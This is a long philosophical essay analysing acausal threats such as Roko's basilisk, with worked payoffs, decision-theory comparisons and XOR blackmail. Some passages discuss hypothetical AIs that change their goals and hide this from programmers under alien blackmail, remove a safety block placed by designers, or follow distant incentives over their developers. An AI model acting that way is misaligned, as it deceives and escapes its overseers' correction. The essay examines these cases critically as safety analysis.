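In an online discussion of acausal threats, a sceptical commenter imagined a scenario from the target's side, in which humans build an AI called TOM. Elsewhere in the multiverse, a superintelligence called EGBERT has made a trillion simulations of TOM for unfathomable reasons. TOM comes to suspect this and decides that it is probably one of the simulations, and therefore at EGBERT's mercy.

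The commenter asks how TOM could know that EGBERT exists, since TOM can't observe it. TOM might accept a theory on which every possible world is real, or the many-worlds interpretation, and conclude that there must be an EGBERT somewhere. But the same theory implies an EGBERT-2 and an EGBERT-3 with conflicting demands, and many worlds in which nobody has simulated TOM. To conclude that it is probably one of EGBERT's simulations, TOM would need to know how common each of these is. The commenter agrees that TOM should take the simulations into account if they do outnumber the originals, but nothing in the story gives TOM a reason to think they do.

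Even if TOM were sure that EGBERT existed, it would still have to find out what EGBERT wanted. Someone in the discussion suggested that TOM could pick up on hints, as people do with a person who won't say what they want. But EGBERT can't send a hint to the TOM on Earth, and a simulation that contains a hint is no longer a faithful copy. A TOM that noticed a genuine hint would therefore know that it was in a simulation, and its obedience would gain EGBERT nothing on Earth. Dr. Evil's case avoids this problem because the PDF can send the same message to the moon and to its laboratory.

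An original could mistake a random glitch for a hint, but a glitch is very unlikely to produce a written demand. Five characters of ordinary computer text are 40 bits, so random noise would match a given five-character message about once in a trillion attempts.

EGBERT could instead rely on something already on Earth, such as what humans have written about Roko's basilisk. Its simulations could reproduce those texts exactly. But the texts show only what humans imagine a threatener would want. They are evidence about EGBERT's demand only if EGBERT has chosen a demand that TOM could guess from them, and they leave out many things EGBERT might want from TOM.

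### How far do rival demands cancel?

The commenter suspects that every attempt to influence another universe will fail because of rivals with contradictory aims. This is plausible for some payoffs but much less plausible for others.

Suppose TOM believes there is a 30% chance that EGBERT will punish it if it refuses some demand. Complying carries a loss of 1 and being punished a loss of 10, so refusing has an expected loss of 3 and TOM should comply. Now suppose TOM also believes there is a 25% chance that another agent, EGBERT-2, will punish it if it complies. The expected loss from complying rises to 3.5 (the original 1, plus 25% of 10), so TOM should refuse. EGBERT is still more likely than EGBERT-2, but with these payoffs TOM should comply only if the difference is more than 10 percentage points.

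The required lead shrinks as the punishment grows. If the punishment is a loss of 1,000, TOM expects to lose 300 by refusing and 251 by complying, and any lead above a tenth of a percentage point is enough. If it is a loss of a million, the threats would cancel only if TOM's credences in the two imaginary beings differed by no more than one in a million, which is unlikely.

Threateners can weaken each other's threats even when they don't want opposite things. Suppose TOM is certain that exactly one of 20 equally likely threateners exists, and each demands a different and incompatible use of TOM's resources. If TOM obeys one of them, its chance of punishment falls from 100% to 95%. Obeying saves it 0.5 on average but loses it 1, so it should ignore them all, even though one of them will punish it. A threatener that foresaw this would gain nothing by making the threat. Here too, a harsher punishment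 changes the answer. If the loss from punishment is 1,000, obeying any one of the 20 saves TOM 50 on average.

So when the punishment is extreme, rivals aren't enough to make a threat harmless. TOM's evidence must also be almost evenly balanced between the threateners, or too poor to show which one it favours. Poor evidence seems the more realistic defence. If TOM can judge the two credences only to within a few percentage points, it can't tell which threatener is ahead by a thousandth of a point. The calculation then doesn't show that TOM should obey EGBERT, and as with Weatherson's vague credences, what TOM should do depends on its rule for acting without precise probabilities.

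### Guessing the demand

Some people think the evidence clearly points one way. In another online discussion, a participant who feared the basilisk compared a superintelligence to a strong chess program. Nobody can predict the program's exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually value a queen above a pawn. Similarly, the participant argued, we may not know what a future AI will ultimately want, but it will probably want to exist, so it would want people to help bring it about.

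An opponent pointed out that two possible AIs might both want to exist but be unable to coexist, in which case they would make opposite demands. Helping the first makes the second less likely to exist, so the second has just as much reason to punish those who help the first as the first has to punish those who don't.

The worried participant suggested that AIs without human values might form a bloc, because they would all gain if humans hurried to build AI of some kind. But such AIs may differ from each other as much as they differ from us, and each needs people to build it rather than another. The comparison with chess is also weak. We can predict how a chess program values its pieces because we know the rules of chess, but nobody has worked out comparable rules for bargaining between minds that never meet.

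Even so, the reply shows that a target doesn't always need to know a threatener's plans in detail. The target might be able to predict the aims of a threatener from its own planet, or one of a similar kind, quite well. A stranger could choose a demand that is easy to guess, but it gains only if that demand happens to be something it wants.

### Replacing the threatener with a society

Critch thinks it is a mistake to focus on a single partner or threatener. If many civilisations can reason about each other, he expects a civilisation to do better by working out what the others value in general, because many of them might then reward it at once. The civilisations could also settle on shared norms, including refusing certain kinds of trade. He calls this "acausal normalcy" and thinks humans have long been doing something roughly similar in moral philosophy.

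His main candidate is a norm of respecting boundaries, such as skin, garden fences and national borders. Under that norm, a civilisation would need another's consent before filling its surroundings with copies of itself or its ideas. He doesn't claim to have proved that distant civilisations accept this. He also warns that such norms aren't self-enforcing. Humans often treat each other badly in spite of them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey them automatically.

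If Critch is right, TOM can ask what most civilisations would approve of instead of guessing what EGBERT wants. That is probably an easier question, and most civilisations seem unlikely to approve of threats to torture copies of strangers. But the participant who feared the basilisk suggested that superintelligences could have norms for protecting each other and still care as little about humans as humans do about the microbes they wash off. Critch's idea would then leave humans unprotected. Agreement among distant minds could even strengthen a threat, because threateners who settled on a single demand would no longer cancel each other out.

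Nobody knows whether such a society exists or what it would agree on. An AI that took the possibility seriously might reach a different conclusion from Critch's, or none at all. In February 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered a similar problem with reward-seeking AIs that might respond to incentives from distant agents as well as from their developers. Such an AI might have no idea which distant incentives to follow, but it would still have to do something. If it gave those incentives more weight than local ones, its developers would have little reason to expect it to do what they wanted.

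The same could happen to TOM. If it cares enormously about avoiding punishment and can't tell which of many threateners is most likely, it might pick one on flimsy evidence or spend its time trying to decide between them. EGBERT would be no more likely to benefit than any of its rivals, but TOM would no longer work for its designers.

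## Is an agent that has never heard of the threat safe?

A threat can't change the behaviour of someone who never receives it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes a parent who says "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" to a child crying too loudly to hear. He also describes a witness in custody. Nobody can tell the witness what to say, so nobody can intimidate him into giving false testimony, even if he guesses that someone would like to punish him.

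An acausal threatener sends no message, so its target receives the threat only by thinking of it. An agent that has never thought of it, like the crying child, behaves the same way whether or not the threat exists, so the threatener gains nothing by punishing it.

Ignorance of a threat protects an agent only if the threatener knows the agent is ignorant. Schelling points out that someone who wrongly believes his threat got through may end up having to carry it out, and then both sides lose. He therefore thinks soldiers facing a riot should avoid eye contact and not blush at the jeers, so that the rioters can see their threats aren't getting through. An agent that has never heard of an acausal threat can't deliberately show its ignorance in this way, because it hasn't imagined the threatener.

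### Punishing agents that never knew

Suppose 100 agents fit a threatener's description. Sixty have never thought of the threat, and none of them happens to do what it demands. The other 40 have thought of it, and 20 of them comply. With the illustrative payoffs, the threatener gains 5 from each agent that complies and loses 1 for each agent it punishes.

| Group | Number | Threatener punishes everyone who doesn't comply | Threatener exempts the unaware |
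|---|---|---|---|
| Aware, comply | 20 | +100 | +100 |
| Aware, refuse | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Unaware | 60 | −60 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | +20 | +80 |

A threatener that can identify the unaware agents should exempt them, since this saves it 60 and doesn't change the other agents' reason to comply. A threatener that can't identify them still gains 20 by threatening everyone, because more than 1/6 of the agents comply. It then punishes 60 agents that it never influenced, and each of them loses 10.

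Under one version of Roko's threat, this could happen to a donor who knew about existential risk but had never imagined an AI that punishes people. A future AI on Earth might be able to work out from the donor's reading and writing that the donor had never thought of such an AI, but a distant threatener with only statistics about humans could not.

Unaware agents can also protect aware ones. If only 15 of the 40 aware agents would comply, a threatener that threatens everyone gains 75 and loses 85. A threatener that can't tell which agents are unaware therefore has no reason to make the threat, and the 25 aware agents who would refuse go unpunished. If it can tell, it can threaten only the aware agents, gaining 75 and losing 25, so it makes the threat and punishes the 25 who refuse.

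Exempting unaware agents gives aware agents a reason to pretend to be unaware. If all 40 aware agents could do this, the 20 compliers would stop complying and the threatener would get nothing, so it would do better to threaten everyone. The exemption works only if the threatener can check what agents have thought about. A threatener that runs detailed simulations of its targets might be able to do this, but most others would not.

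### Unawareness, doubt and vague ideas

Being unaware of a threat is different from thinking it improbable. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin compare an unaware agent to someone playing a board game without knowing one of its crucial rules. The player has never thought of the rule, and may discover it halfway through the game.

A threatener can overcome a target's doubt by making the punishment harsher, at least if the target simply weighs expected losses. At a credence of 5%, for example, the target should refuse if the punishment is a loss of 10 but comply if it is a loss of 100. An agent unaware of the threat makes no such calculation, so the severity of the punishment doesn't affect what it does.

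Many people have heard of acausal threats but can't model a threatener. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* had been thinking about the subject for about ten months and feared having thought about it in too much detail. The commenter described imagining some characteristics of an AI, an alien or a human "in a kind of general way". Thoughts this vague can frighten someone into doing things, but they don't depend on what any real threatener would do, so they give a threatener no more reason to follow through than complete ignorance does.

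An agent can know that there are things it hasn't thought of. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) extends game theory to players who don't know the whole structure of the game, including players who realise that an opponent may have moves they can't think of. Such an agent might suspect that someone is threatening it in a way it hasn't imagined. But it doesn't know what the threatener wants it to do, so the suspicion gives it no reason to choose one action over another.

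### When other people know

In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo holds a prisoner whom he intends to execute but has no reason to torture. The prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo finds her attractive and proposes a dishonourable bargain, and when she refuses, he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. Schelling observes that the sister would have been better off if she had never made herself known, because Angelo would have had nobody to threaten.

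However, the brother's ignorance doesn't protect him. Angelo would have a reason to threaten to torture him even if the brother knew nothing about the bargain, because the sister knows about it and cares what happens to him. An acausal threatener could likewise use an unaware agent as a hostage if another agent has worked out the threat and cares about the hostage.

This means a threatener may sometimes gain by refusing to exempt agents who haven't heard of the threat. If it exempts them, telling an ignorant friend about the threat harms her, because she would have lost nothing and now loses 1 by complying or 10 by refusing. If it punishes everyone who doesn't comply, telling her lets her comply and lose 1 instead of 10, so aware agents who care about their friends have a reason to spread the news.

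In the example with 100 agents, suppose that when the threatener exempts nobody, each of the 20 compliers tells two unaware friends, and half of those friends comply. Then 40 agents comply and 60 don't, so the threatener gains 200 and loses 60, for a net gain of 140. It would net only 80 by exempting the unaware. If each complier told only one friend, the two policies would be equally good for it. The threatener benefits only if the compliers who tell their friends know which policy it has adopted, and that is hard to know without ever having had contact with it.

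Yudkowsky's decision to delete Roko's post makes sense as a precaution against a threatener that would spare people who had never heard of the threat. If the threatener were going to punish everyone, deleting the post wouldn't have protected anybody.

### Choosing not to know

Schelling describes a driver who knows that a policeman is directing traffic. If the driver sees the policeman's signals and ignores them, the policeman has to give him a ticket, but if the driver takes care not to look, the policeman may merely think he is stupid and let him go. Children avoid a parent's warning glance for the same reason, and adults avoid asking for permission when they expect a refusal. Schelling also mentions drugging one's own brain and moving somewhere conspicuously remote as more drastic ways to evade extortion.

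A threatener that exempts unaware agents gives others a reason to stay unaware. Suppose that 10 of the 20 compliers notice that they are about to work out the threat and stop thinking about it. The threatener gains 50 from the other 10 and loses 20 by punishing the aware refusers, so its net gain falls from 80 to 30. It would like to punish deliberate ignorance while still exempting the 60 agents who never had any idea of the threat. If that made the 10 agents comply, its net gain would return to 80.

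But a penalty for deliberate ignorance is another threat, and the target has to receive that one too. Suppose Alice has Bob's source code in a sealed envelope. She suspects that it contains a threat and that she will be safe if she doesn't read it. Bob could add a rule to his program that punishes her for leaving the envelope sealed, but she would have to open it to find out whether he has. Until she does, her guess about the rule is the same whether or not the rule is there, so adding it doesn't make her any more likely to look.

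The rule could influence Alice only if she knew about it without opening the envelope. She might know enough about how agents like Bob reason to predict that they would all include the rule. Avoiding the details of a particular threatener protects her less as she learns more about threateners in general.

In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, Horosphere suggests that someone who has thought deeply enough about the basilisk may have crossed a "logical event horizon", beyond which trying to return to ignorance makes things worse. The AI would torture such a person for as long as would have been needed to convince them if they had considered it.

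Horosphere is right that people decide to forget something while they still know it, so a threatener could in principle deter them from forgetting. But the threat works only on someone who can tell that the penalty is real, and Horosphere gives no reason to think a human can. It also can't influence someone who has already stopped thinking about the subject, however long the threatened punishment is.

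### Agents that will find out later

An agent that is unaware of a threat today may think of it next year. If it can still do what the threatener wants at that point, the threatener has a reason to include it in the target class now. The threatener gains nothing by punishing what the agent did before it thought of the threat, but it can commit to punishing the agent for refusing after that.

A threatener may be unable to tell which agents will find out in time. Suppose a fraction *a* of some group will do so, and half of those will comply, as in the example above. If the threatener punishes every member that doesn't comply, its average gain per member is

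5(*a*/2) − (1 − *a*/2) = 3*a* − 1,

so the threat is profitable when more than a third of the group finds out in time. An agent that never finds out could still be unlucky enough to belong to a group in which many others do. This could happen to someone in a community that discusses decision theory a great deal, even if that person always skips those discussions.

### Policies that came before the threat

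An agent might also adopt a policy before it has thought of the threat, and keep to it afterwards. An agent can only compare policies across the possibilities it has thought of, so UDT does not clearly recommend this, though it may seem to. Macé and colleagues ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a new possibility.

Their example is based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going (dare). One driver is a perfect predictor. It predicts how the other driver will respond and moves first, and she sees its move before making her own. She loses nothing if it swerves and she dares, 1 if it dares and she swerves, and 10 if both dare and crash. These match the target's payoffs in the earlier worked example, with swerving in place of complying and the crash in place of punishment.

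If she always dares, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves. But there may be "crazy" predictors, which dare whatever they foresee. Suppose that before the game starts, she assigns probability *p* to facing a crazy one. Her expected loss from always daring is then 10*p*. If her policy is instead to swerve whenever the predictor dares, both kinds of predictor will dare and she loses 1. She should therefore be willing to swerve when *p* is above 1/10.

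Suppose she commits to always daring before it occurs to her that a predictor might be crazy. Then the predictor dares, and she thinks of the possibility for the first time. If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores it and sticks to her plan. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start if she had thought of them, and follows the policy that would have looked best then. If she decides the two kinds of predictor should have been equally likely, *p* is 1/2 and always daring has an expected loss of 5, so she swerves.

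The predictor's move only makes her think of a possibility her original plan left out. She doesn't treat it as evidence that the predictor is crazy, as an agent that updated in the ordinary way would.

A normal predictor can exploit this by daring, because it knows she will then think of crazy predictors and swerve. She loses 1 to an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also consider an agent that goes back to its old policy whenever revising it would allow this sort of exploitation. That agent does better against normal predictors but crashes into crazy ones. They show that in general no agent can avoid both problems, and they prefer the agent that is sometimes exploited. Demski (2024) also defends open-mindedness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

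One reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that revoking a commitment in any way loses value. Macé, Clifton and Kollin replied that the agent loses no expected value by its current standards, because it does what would have been best according to the probabilities it now thinks it should have started with. That seems a fair answer if those probabilities are reasonable. Another commenter objected that an adversary can still choose what to make the agent aware of, and the normal predictor does this.

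But the predictor makes the driver think of crazy predictors by doing something she can see. A threatener in an unreachable part of the universe can't do this, so it has to rely on the agent thinking of the threat unprompted. If it predicts that an open-minded agent will think of the threat and then comply, it has a reason to commit to carrying it out, and the agent's earlier policy offers no protection.

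Threats won't influence a closed-minded agent with a policy of refusing them, though a threatener that can't recognise closed-minded agents may still punish it. An agent can't always be closed-minded, because a plan it made without thinking of some situation may not cover that situation.

An open-minded agent won't necessarily give in. If it decides that it should have given a 1% probability to threateners that punish refusal regardless of what they foresee, it keeps refusing, at least with these payoffs. It is hard to say how an agent should choose that probability. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, an agent that thinks of something new keeps the ratios between its old credences the same. But the rule doesn't specify how much credence to give the new possibility, and in this case that credence determines whether the agent complies.

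### Building an AI that doesn't think about it

People who design an AI could try to keep it permanently unaware of such threats, as Yudkowsky proposes in Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*. One danger he wants to avoid is blackmail, where an AI might conclude that a distant paperclip maximiser would do something terrible unless the AI changed its own goals to making paperclips and hid the change from its programmers. Another is that the AI might model a hostile superintelligence so well that it created one inside itself. No known task requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences, so he suggests finding a way to keep the first such AI from thinking about aliens at all. He adds that an agent that can't model such minds or consider theories like FDT poses no danger.

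This kind of restriction is called an epistemic exclusion. An AI with an epistemic exclusion doesn't model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only in a restricted way (Arbital, *Epistemic exclusion*). If the exclusion is stable, the AI doesn't want to model that part any better.

Nobody knows how to build an agent that stays ignorant of the threat, mainly because most facts are connected to many others. Suppose we want an AI that can predict everything except what is in your basement. To predict your electricity bill, it may have to allow for a freezer down there. It could end up with something that works like a model of the basement without technically being one. An AI mathematician that must never learn whether 333 is prime would have similar trouble. It might have to avoid adding up the digits, and it would need to be careful about multiplying 3 by 111. An AI that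 wondered why we see no signs of alien life would soon come close to thinking about distant superintelligences.

A participant in an online discussion argues that even a successful exclusion wouldn't last. He imagines a limited superintelligence that reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a mysterious figure whose delayed replies suggest that he may be beyond Earth. The AI realises that it too has only indirect evidence about who is communicating with it. While trying to verify that its creators are human, it notices a mental block whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its values.

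The AI can't rule out that alien superintelligences have already taken control of it, installed the block themselves and are now impersonating humanity, even though the block looks like a well-meant safety measure. Because the AI cares about the real humans, it feels obliged to remove the block and find out whether this has happened.

The AI in the story can suspect distant superintelligences of tampering with its mind only because the exclusion has already failed. It can think about them, their motives and their methods, and the block interferes only when the AI relates them to its own values. A more thorough exclusion would have prevented the suspicion. So the argument is a good reason to distrust a partial block that an AI can notice, but it doesn't show that an AI would remove a complete one. The difficulty of separating one fact from others is a better reason to doubt that a complete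 block is possible.

The participant would prefer an AI with a reliable "logical immune system", which could think about such things without being harmed, but has no idea how to make one. A sceptical commenter below Yudkowsky's proposal also doubts that exclusion is the right approach. The commenter thinks that an AI with that much internal computing power will already be thinking about how to think, so what matters is whether it judges its own robustness accurately, a problem designers would need to solve anyway. Yudkowsky replies that he is worried about an AI whose preferences make it use only a fraction of its abilities. A hostile mind inside it could be smaller than the AI and still be dangerous, because nothing would hold that mind back.

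A complete exclusion may be unnecessary. The definition of an epistemic exclusion allows for crude models, and Yudkowsky's article suggests that a block that works well enough in practice might be enough. An AI could know that distant superintelligences might exist without being able to predict what any of them would do, much like a person who has heard of the basilisk but can't model it.

A threatener could treat the exclusion as deliberate ignorance and try to penalise it. An AI that never thought about the penalty couldn't respond to it. The people who decided to build the AI that way could respond, but a penalty that a threatener had a reason to carry out would influence them only if they could tell it apart from one they had made up.

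## Does rejecting the premises protect an agent?

A sceptic, unlike an unaware agent, has thought about the threat and decided that it depends on a false premise. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes the argument as a stack of "not at all robust propositions". *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a post on Freethought Blogs, counts about five very specific ideas that a person would have to accept, one of which Yudkowsky invented. According to the post, the AI would punish only people who know about the basilisk and believe in it, because it has no reason to threaten anyone whose behaviour won't change.

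Rejecting the premises seems to protect an agent from an AI that can tell who believes in it and punishes only to influence people. But few threats need all of the premises. Some must be true before anyone comes to harm, while others matter only because the threatener or the target accepts them.

### What each premise does

| Premise | For the harm to happen | What the threatener must accept | What the target must believe to comply |
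|---|---|---|---|
| The threatener exists or will exist | Must be true | Nothing further | That this is likely enough |
| It follows through | Must be true | A reason to punish, unless something already binds it | That this is likely enough |
| Copies are possible and can be conscious | Must be true if the threat is only to copies | That it can make something the target will take for a copy | That this is likely enough, if the threat is only to copies |
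| The target might be a copy, or cares about copies | Makes no difference | That the target thinks so | One or the other, if the threat is only to copies |
| Choices can matter without causing anything | Makes no difference | This, if it decides after the target has acted and has no other reason to punish | This, if the threatener acts on a prediction it has already made |

How likely punishment must be before a target should comply depends on the payoffs. With the illustrative payoffs, a target facing a later agent should comply if the chance of punishment is above 10%. Suppose the threat depends on five independent premises, and the target thinks each is 60% likely to be true. The chance that all five hold is about 8%, so the target should refuse, even though it thinks each premise is more likely true than false. If it thinks each is 70% likely, the chance is about 17% and it should comply.

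If an AI arrives while its target is still alive, its threat depends on only two premises: that the AI will exist and that it will follow through. If each premise has a credence of 60%, the threat has a 36% chance of being real. In the comments, the Freethought Blogs post explains that the basilisk involves clones only because people presume they will be dead by the time the AI takes over, so doubts about clones don't protect an agent from an AI that arrives sooner.

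Another commenter argues that two of the basilisk's premises conflict. In one common version, the AI punishes people for delaying because some of those who died in the meantime could have been saved. If the AI can reconstruct the dead accurately enough to torture them, the commenter says, it can also reconstruct them to save them, so the delay did no lasting harm. If it can't, it will only be torturing a different person. This is a good objection to the version based on delay. It works less well against Roko's version, in which donations also make the AI more likely to exist, because an AI that never exists can't reconstruct anyone.

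### Being a copy and caring about one

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* rejects the idea that a clone of its author would be him. It even denies that he is the same person as his future self, and describes selfish concern for a clone as baffling. One commenter ranks clones of himself below his family, his friends and everyone else except "Hitler-types", and suggests that the AI would do better to threaten his family.

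How much this attitude protects someone depends on when the copy's experiences begin to differ from the original's. Suppose the AI builds a copy with all the target's memories, and the copy's first new experience is waking up in a torture chamber. A person deciding today whether to donate knows that they aren't in the chamber, so the threat can influence them only if they care what happens to the copy. If they give its suffering a fifth of the weight they give their own, its torture counts as a loss of 2, and they should comply only if the AI is more than 50% likely to follow through. If they give it less than a tenth, they should refuse even if they are certain that the AI will follow through.

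If the copy also experiences making the decision, a person who says "I don't care about my clone" may be the simulated copy. Dr. Evil's indifference to duplicates likewise gave him no reason to think he wasn't one.

A sceptic could answer that no simulation is conscious. If that is true, anyone who is conscious can be sure of being the original, and the threat fails however many simulations the threatener runs. If it is false, a simulated sceptic will follow the same argument to the wrong conclusion. The original refuses in both cases. The threatener doesn't need an opinion on whether its simulations are conscious, because it could influence a worried target with simulations that feel nothing.

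The commenter's alternative, a threat to family and friends, requires only that the target cares about somebody the threatener can reach, whatever the target believes about copies.

### Are only unusual decision theorists at risk?

In 2014, *Slate* said the basilisk posed no threat to anyone who didn't subscribe to the theories behind it, and singled out people committed to timeless decision theory as the ones at risk. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* also makes the danger depend on belief. It compares the basilisk to Newcomb's problem and says the paradox there lies in whether the player believes the predictor is infallible.

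A threat can work even if the predictor is fallible. Suppose an EDT agent is sure that a predictor with accuracy *a* will punish any refusal it predicts. With the illustrative payoffs, the agent loses 10*a* on average by refusing and 1 + 10(1 − *a*) by complying, so it should comply whenever *a* is above 55%. A CDT agent refuses even if the predictor never makes a mistake, so believing in the predictor isn't enough to make an agent comply.

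*Slate*'s claim fails in Roko's scenario, where the AI exists later in the same world and finds out who helped. Refusing can then cause punishment in the ordinary way, as in the worked example, so even a CDT target should comply if punishment is likely enough.

The AI, rather than the target, may need an unusual decision theory to have a reason to punish, as Bob did with Alice. A CDT agent would punish only if it had something further to gain, such as a reputation for carrying out its threats, or if its designers had already bound it to do so.

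So whether the target should comply depends on which theory it thinks the AI follows, even if its own theory stays the same. Suppose a CDT target thinks there is a 25% chance that an AI of the relevant kind will exist. If it thinks half of such AIs would follow a theory that led them to punish, it faces a 12.5% chance of punishment and should comply. If it thinks only one in 20 would, the chance is 1.25% and it should refuse. These credences are invented, and a human would struggle to justify any figure.

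Following an unusual theory can make an agent safer. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a CDT agent pays, while an agent that selects policies refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, Mechanical Blackmail, in which both CDT and EDT agents pay. FDT agents would refuse, so they never receive the demand.

Accepting an unusual decision theory doesn't always put someone at risk either. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes two embezzlers in a one-off prisoner's dilemma who know little about how the other makes decisions, and argues that each should defect, as CDT recommends. Someone who accepts FDT and would cooperate with an exact copy of herself may know as little about a distant AI as the embezzlers do about each other. If so, she has little reason to think that the AI's conduct depends on hers.

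### Three theories against three threats

The table assumes that the target has heard of the threat and finds it credible. The holder of copies punishes each copy for that copy's own refusal. The distant predictor can't affect the target, but it can harm something the target values, such as other people.

| Target follows | Later agent that sees what the target did | Holder of indistinguishable copies | Distant predictor |
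|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Complies if punishment is likely enough | Complies if it is likely enough to be a copy | Refuses |
| EDT | Complies if punishment is likely enough | Complies if it is likely enough to be a copy | Complies if the predictor is likely enough to exist and accurate enough |
| FDT | Complies if the agent would punish even those it expected to refuse | Complies if the holder would do the same, and the target's original values give the copies enough weight | Complies if the predictor would do the same, and models the target's reasoning |

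When the threatening agent exists later than its target, CDT and EDT targets make the same choice, because refusal is correlated with punishment only by causing it. An FDT target makes the same calculation if the agent would punish every refuser, whether or not it expected the refusal, but refuses if the agent would have left alone anyone it expected to refuse.

In Dr. Evil's case, refusing causes the torture if he is Dup, so CDT and EDT both recommend surrendering if his credence that he is Dup is above 1/11. Objections to INDIFFERENCE affect what that credence should be, but not what either theory recommends at a given credence. An FDT agent chooses a policy for everyone who runs its procedure. If it gave Dup's welfare a weight of *w* before the message arrived, it loses 1 by surrendering and 10*w* by refusing, so it surrenders if *w* is above 1/10. This assumes that the PDF would have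 made and tortured Dup regardless of what the PDF predicted.

The CDT answer changes if the threatener punishes copies for what the original does. Suppose the PDF will torture Dup if Dr. Evil refuses, whatever Dup does. A selfish CDT agent reasons that if he is Dup, his choice doesn't affect whether he is tortured, and if he is Dr. Evil, the PDF can't hurt him, so he refuses. An EDT agent reasons that if he is Dup and refuses, Dr. Evil has almost certainly refused too, so he surrenders at the same credence of 1/11 as before. An FDT agent with enough concern for Dup also surrenders, since the same procedure determines both choices.

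The basilisk often takes this form, with the AI torturing a clone because the original didn't donate. *Slate* is then closer to the truth, because a selfish CDT agent has no reason to comply, whether or not it might be the clone. But a CDT agent that cares about the clone has a reason to donate, because doing so can prevent the torture.

A distant predictor gives a CDT target no reason to comply, however much the target cares about the victims, because refusing doesn't cause their suffering. For an EDT target, let *q* be its credence that the predictor exists and will punish predicted refusal. With the illustrative payoffs, it should comply when

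10*q*(2*a* − 1) > 1.

*q* has to be above about 10% if the predictor is 99% accurate, and above 50% if it is only 60% accurate. FDT recommends complying in similar circumstances, but only if the predictor models the target's reasoning and would punish predicted refusers even when it gained nothing from them. A target that cares only about its own surroundings can ignore the predictor under any of the three theories.

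A CDT agent can have reason to comply if the predictor works by running a conscious simulation of the target, because the agent might be that simulation, and then its choice would cause the harm. If the agent cares about the victims whether or not it is simulated, it should comply when its credence that it is the simulation is above 1/11.

A CDT agent might also change itself before a predictor examines it. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat an argument that a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before Newcomb's predictor made her prediction. Similarly, an agent that expected a local threatener to scan its brain next year might make itself compliant now. A CDT agent has no such reason to change itself for a predictor in an unreachable part of the universe, because it cannot affect anything that predictor observes.

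### XOR blackmail

EDT is more exposed than CDT to threats based on prediction, and critics argue that it lets people exploit an agent even without threatening it. Their best-known example is XOR blackmail. (XOR, or "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two statements is true.) In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 in damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

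- the house has no termites, and the agent will pay
- the house has termites, and the agent will not pay

For simplicity, the predictor never makes a mistake. There are four possibilities.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| The agent would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

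If the letter arrives, an EDT agent considers only the two cells that include a letter. If she pays, she is certain that she has no termites and will lose $1,000. If she refuses, she is certain that she has termites and will lose $1,000,000. She pays because paying is much better news.

A CDT agent reasons that paying won't change whether she has termites. However likely she thinks termites are, paying leaves her $1,000 poorer, so she refuses. An FDT agent compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing. Her policy determines whether she receives the letter but not whether she has termites. If she has termites, she loses $1,000,000 under either policy. If she doesn't, she loses $1,000 under a policy of paying and nothing under a policy of refusing, so she refuses too.

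Soares and Fallenstein gave an earlier version with larger sums. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million under the same rule. If four of 1,000 such agents face a scandal and all 1,000 are payers, 996 receive the message and pay, while the other four lose $150 million each without receiving it. The average loss is $100.2 million. If all 1,000 are refusers, only the four facing a scandal receive the message, and the average loss is $0.6 million.

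XOR blackmail isn't a threat in the sense used here, because the predictor neither causes the termites nor offers to remove them. It isn't acausal either, because it works only once the agent has received the letter. Before then, an EDT agent can see that agents who refuse do better, and would choose to be one. A stranger in another part of the universe couldn't send the letter. But the case shows that an EDT agent may give something up because its choice is correlated with a harm that nobody's choice affects.

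### What defenders of EDT reply

One reply is Ellery Eells's tickle defence. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who feels an urge (or "tickle") to smoke already has evidence of the lesion. Once she accounts for the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence about her health, so EDT permits it. Another reply, Richard Jeffrey's ratification defence, allows only choices that an agent would still endorse once she knew she was going to make them.

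Neither defence helps in XOR blackmail. Even if an agent knows her own inclinations perfectly, the link between paying and having no termites remains, because the truth of the letter guarantees it. And if she knows that she is going to pay, she is still glad to be paying. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) concludes that the two defences can't save EDT when the correlation between the bad choice and the good outcome is perfect.

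If a fallible predictor judges the agent only by her inclinations, however, and she knows those inclinations too, her final choice may give her no further evidence about the termites. An EDT agent that reasons this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. It would therefore refuse a similar predictor's threat, and its answers in the table would look more like CDT's. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) describes a newer theory of deliberation by Simon Huttegger that also tries to bring the verdicts of EDT and CDT together. An EDT target's response may therefore depend on which version of EDT it follows.

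Other defenders accept that ordinary EDT pays but say that an updateless form wouldn't. An updateless EDT agent picks the policy that would be the best news before any letter arrives. It compares the rows of the table, as an FDT agent does, and refuses to pay. This seems a fair defence of updateless EDT. It also suggests that an ordinary EDT agent would want to change its own decision theory if it expected such a letter.

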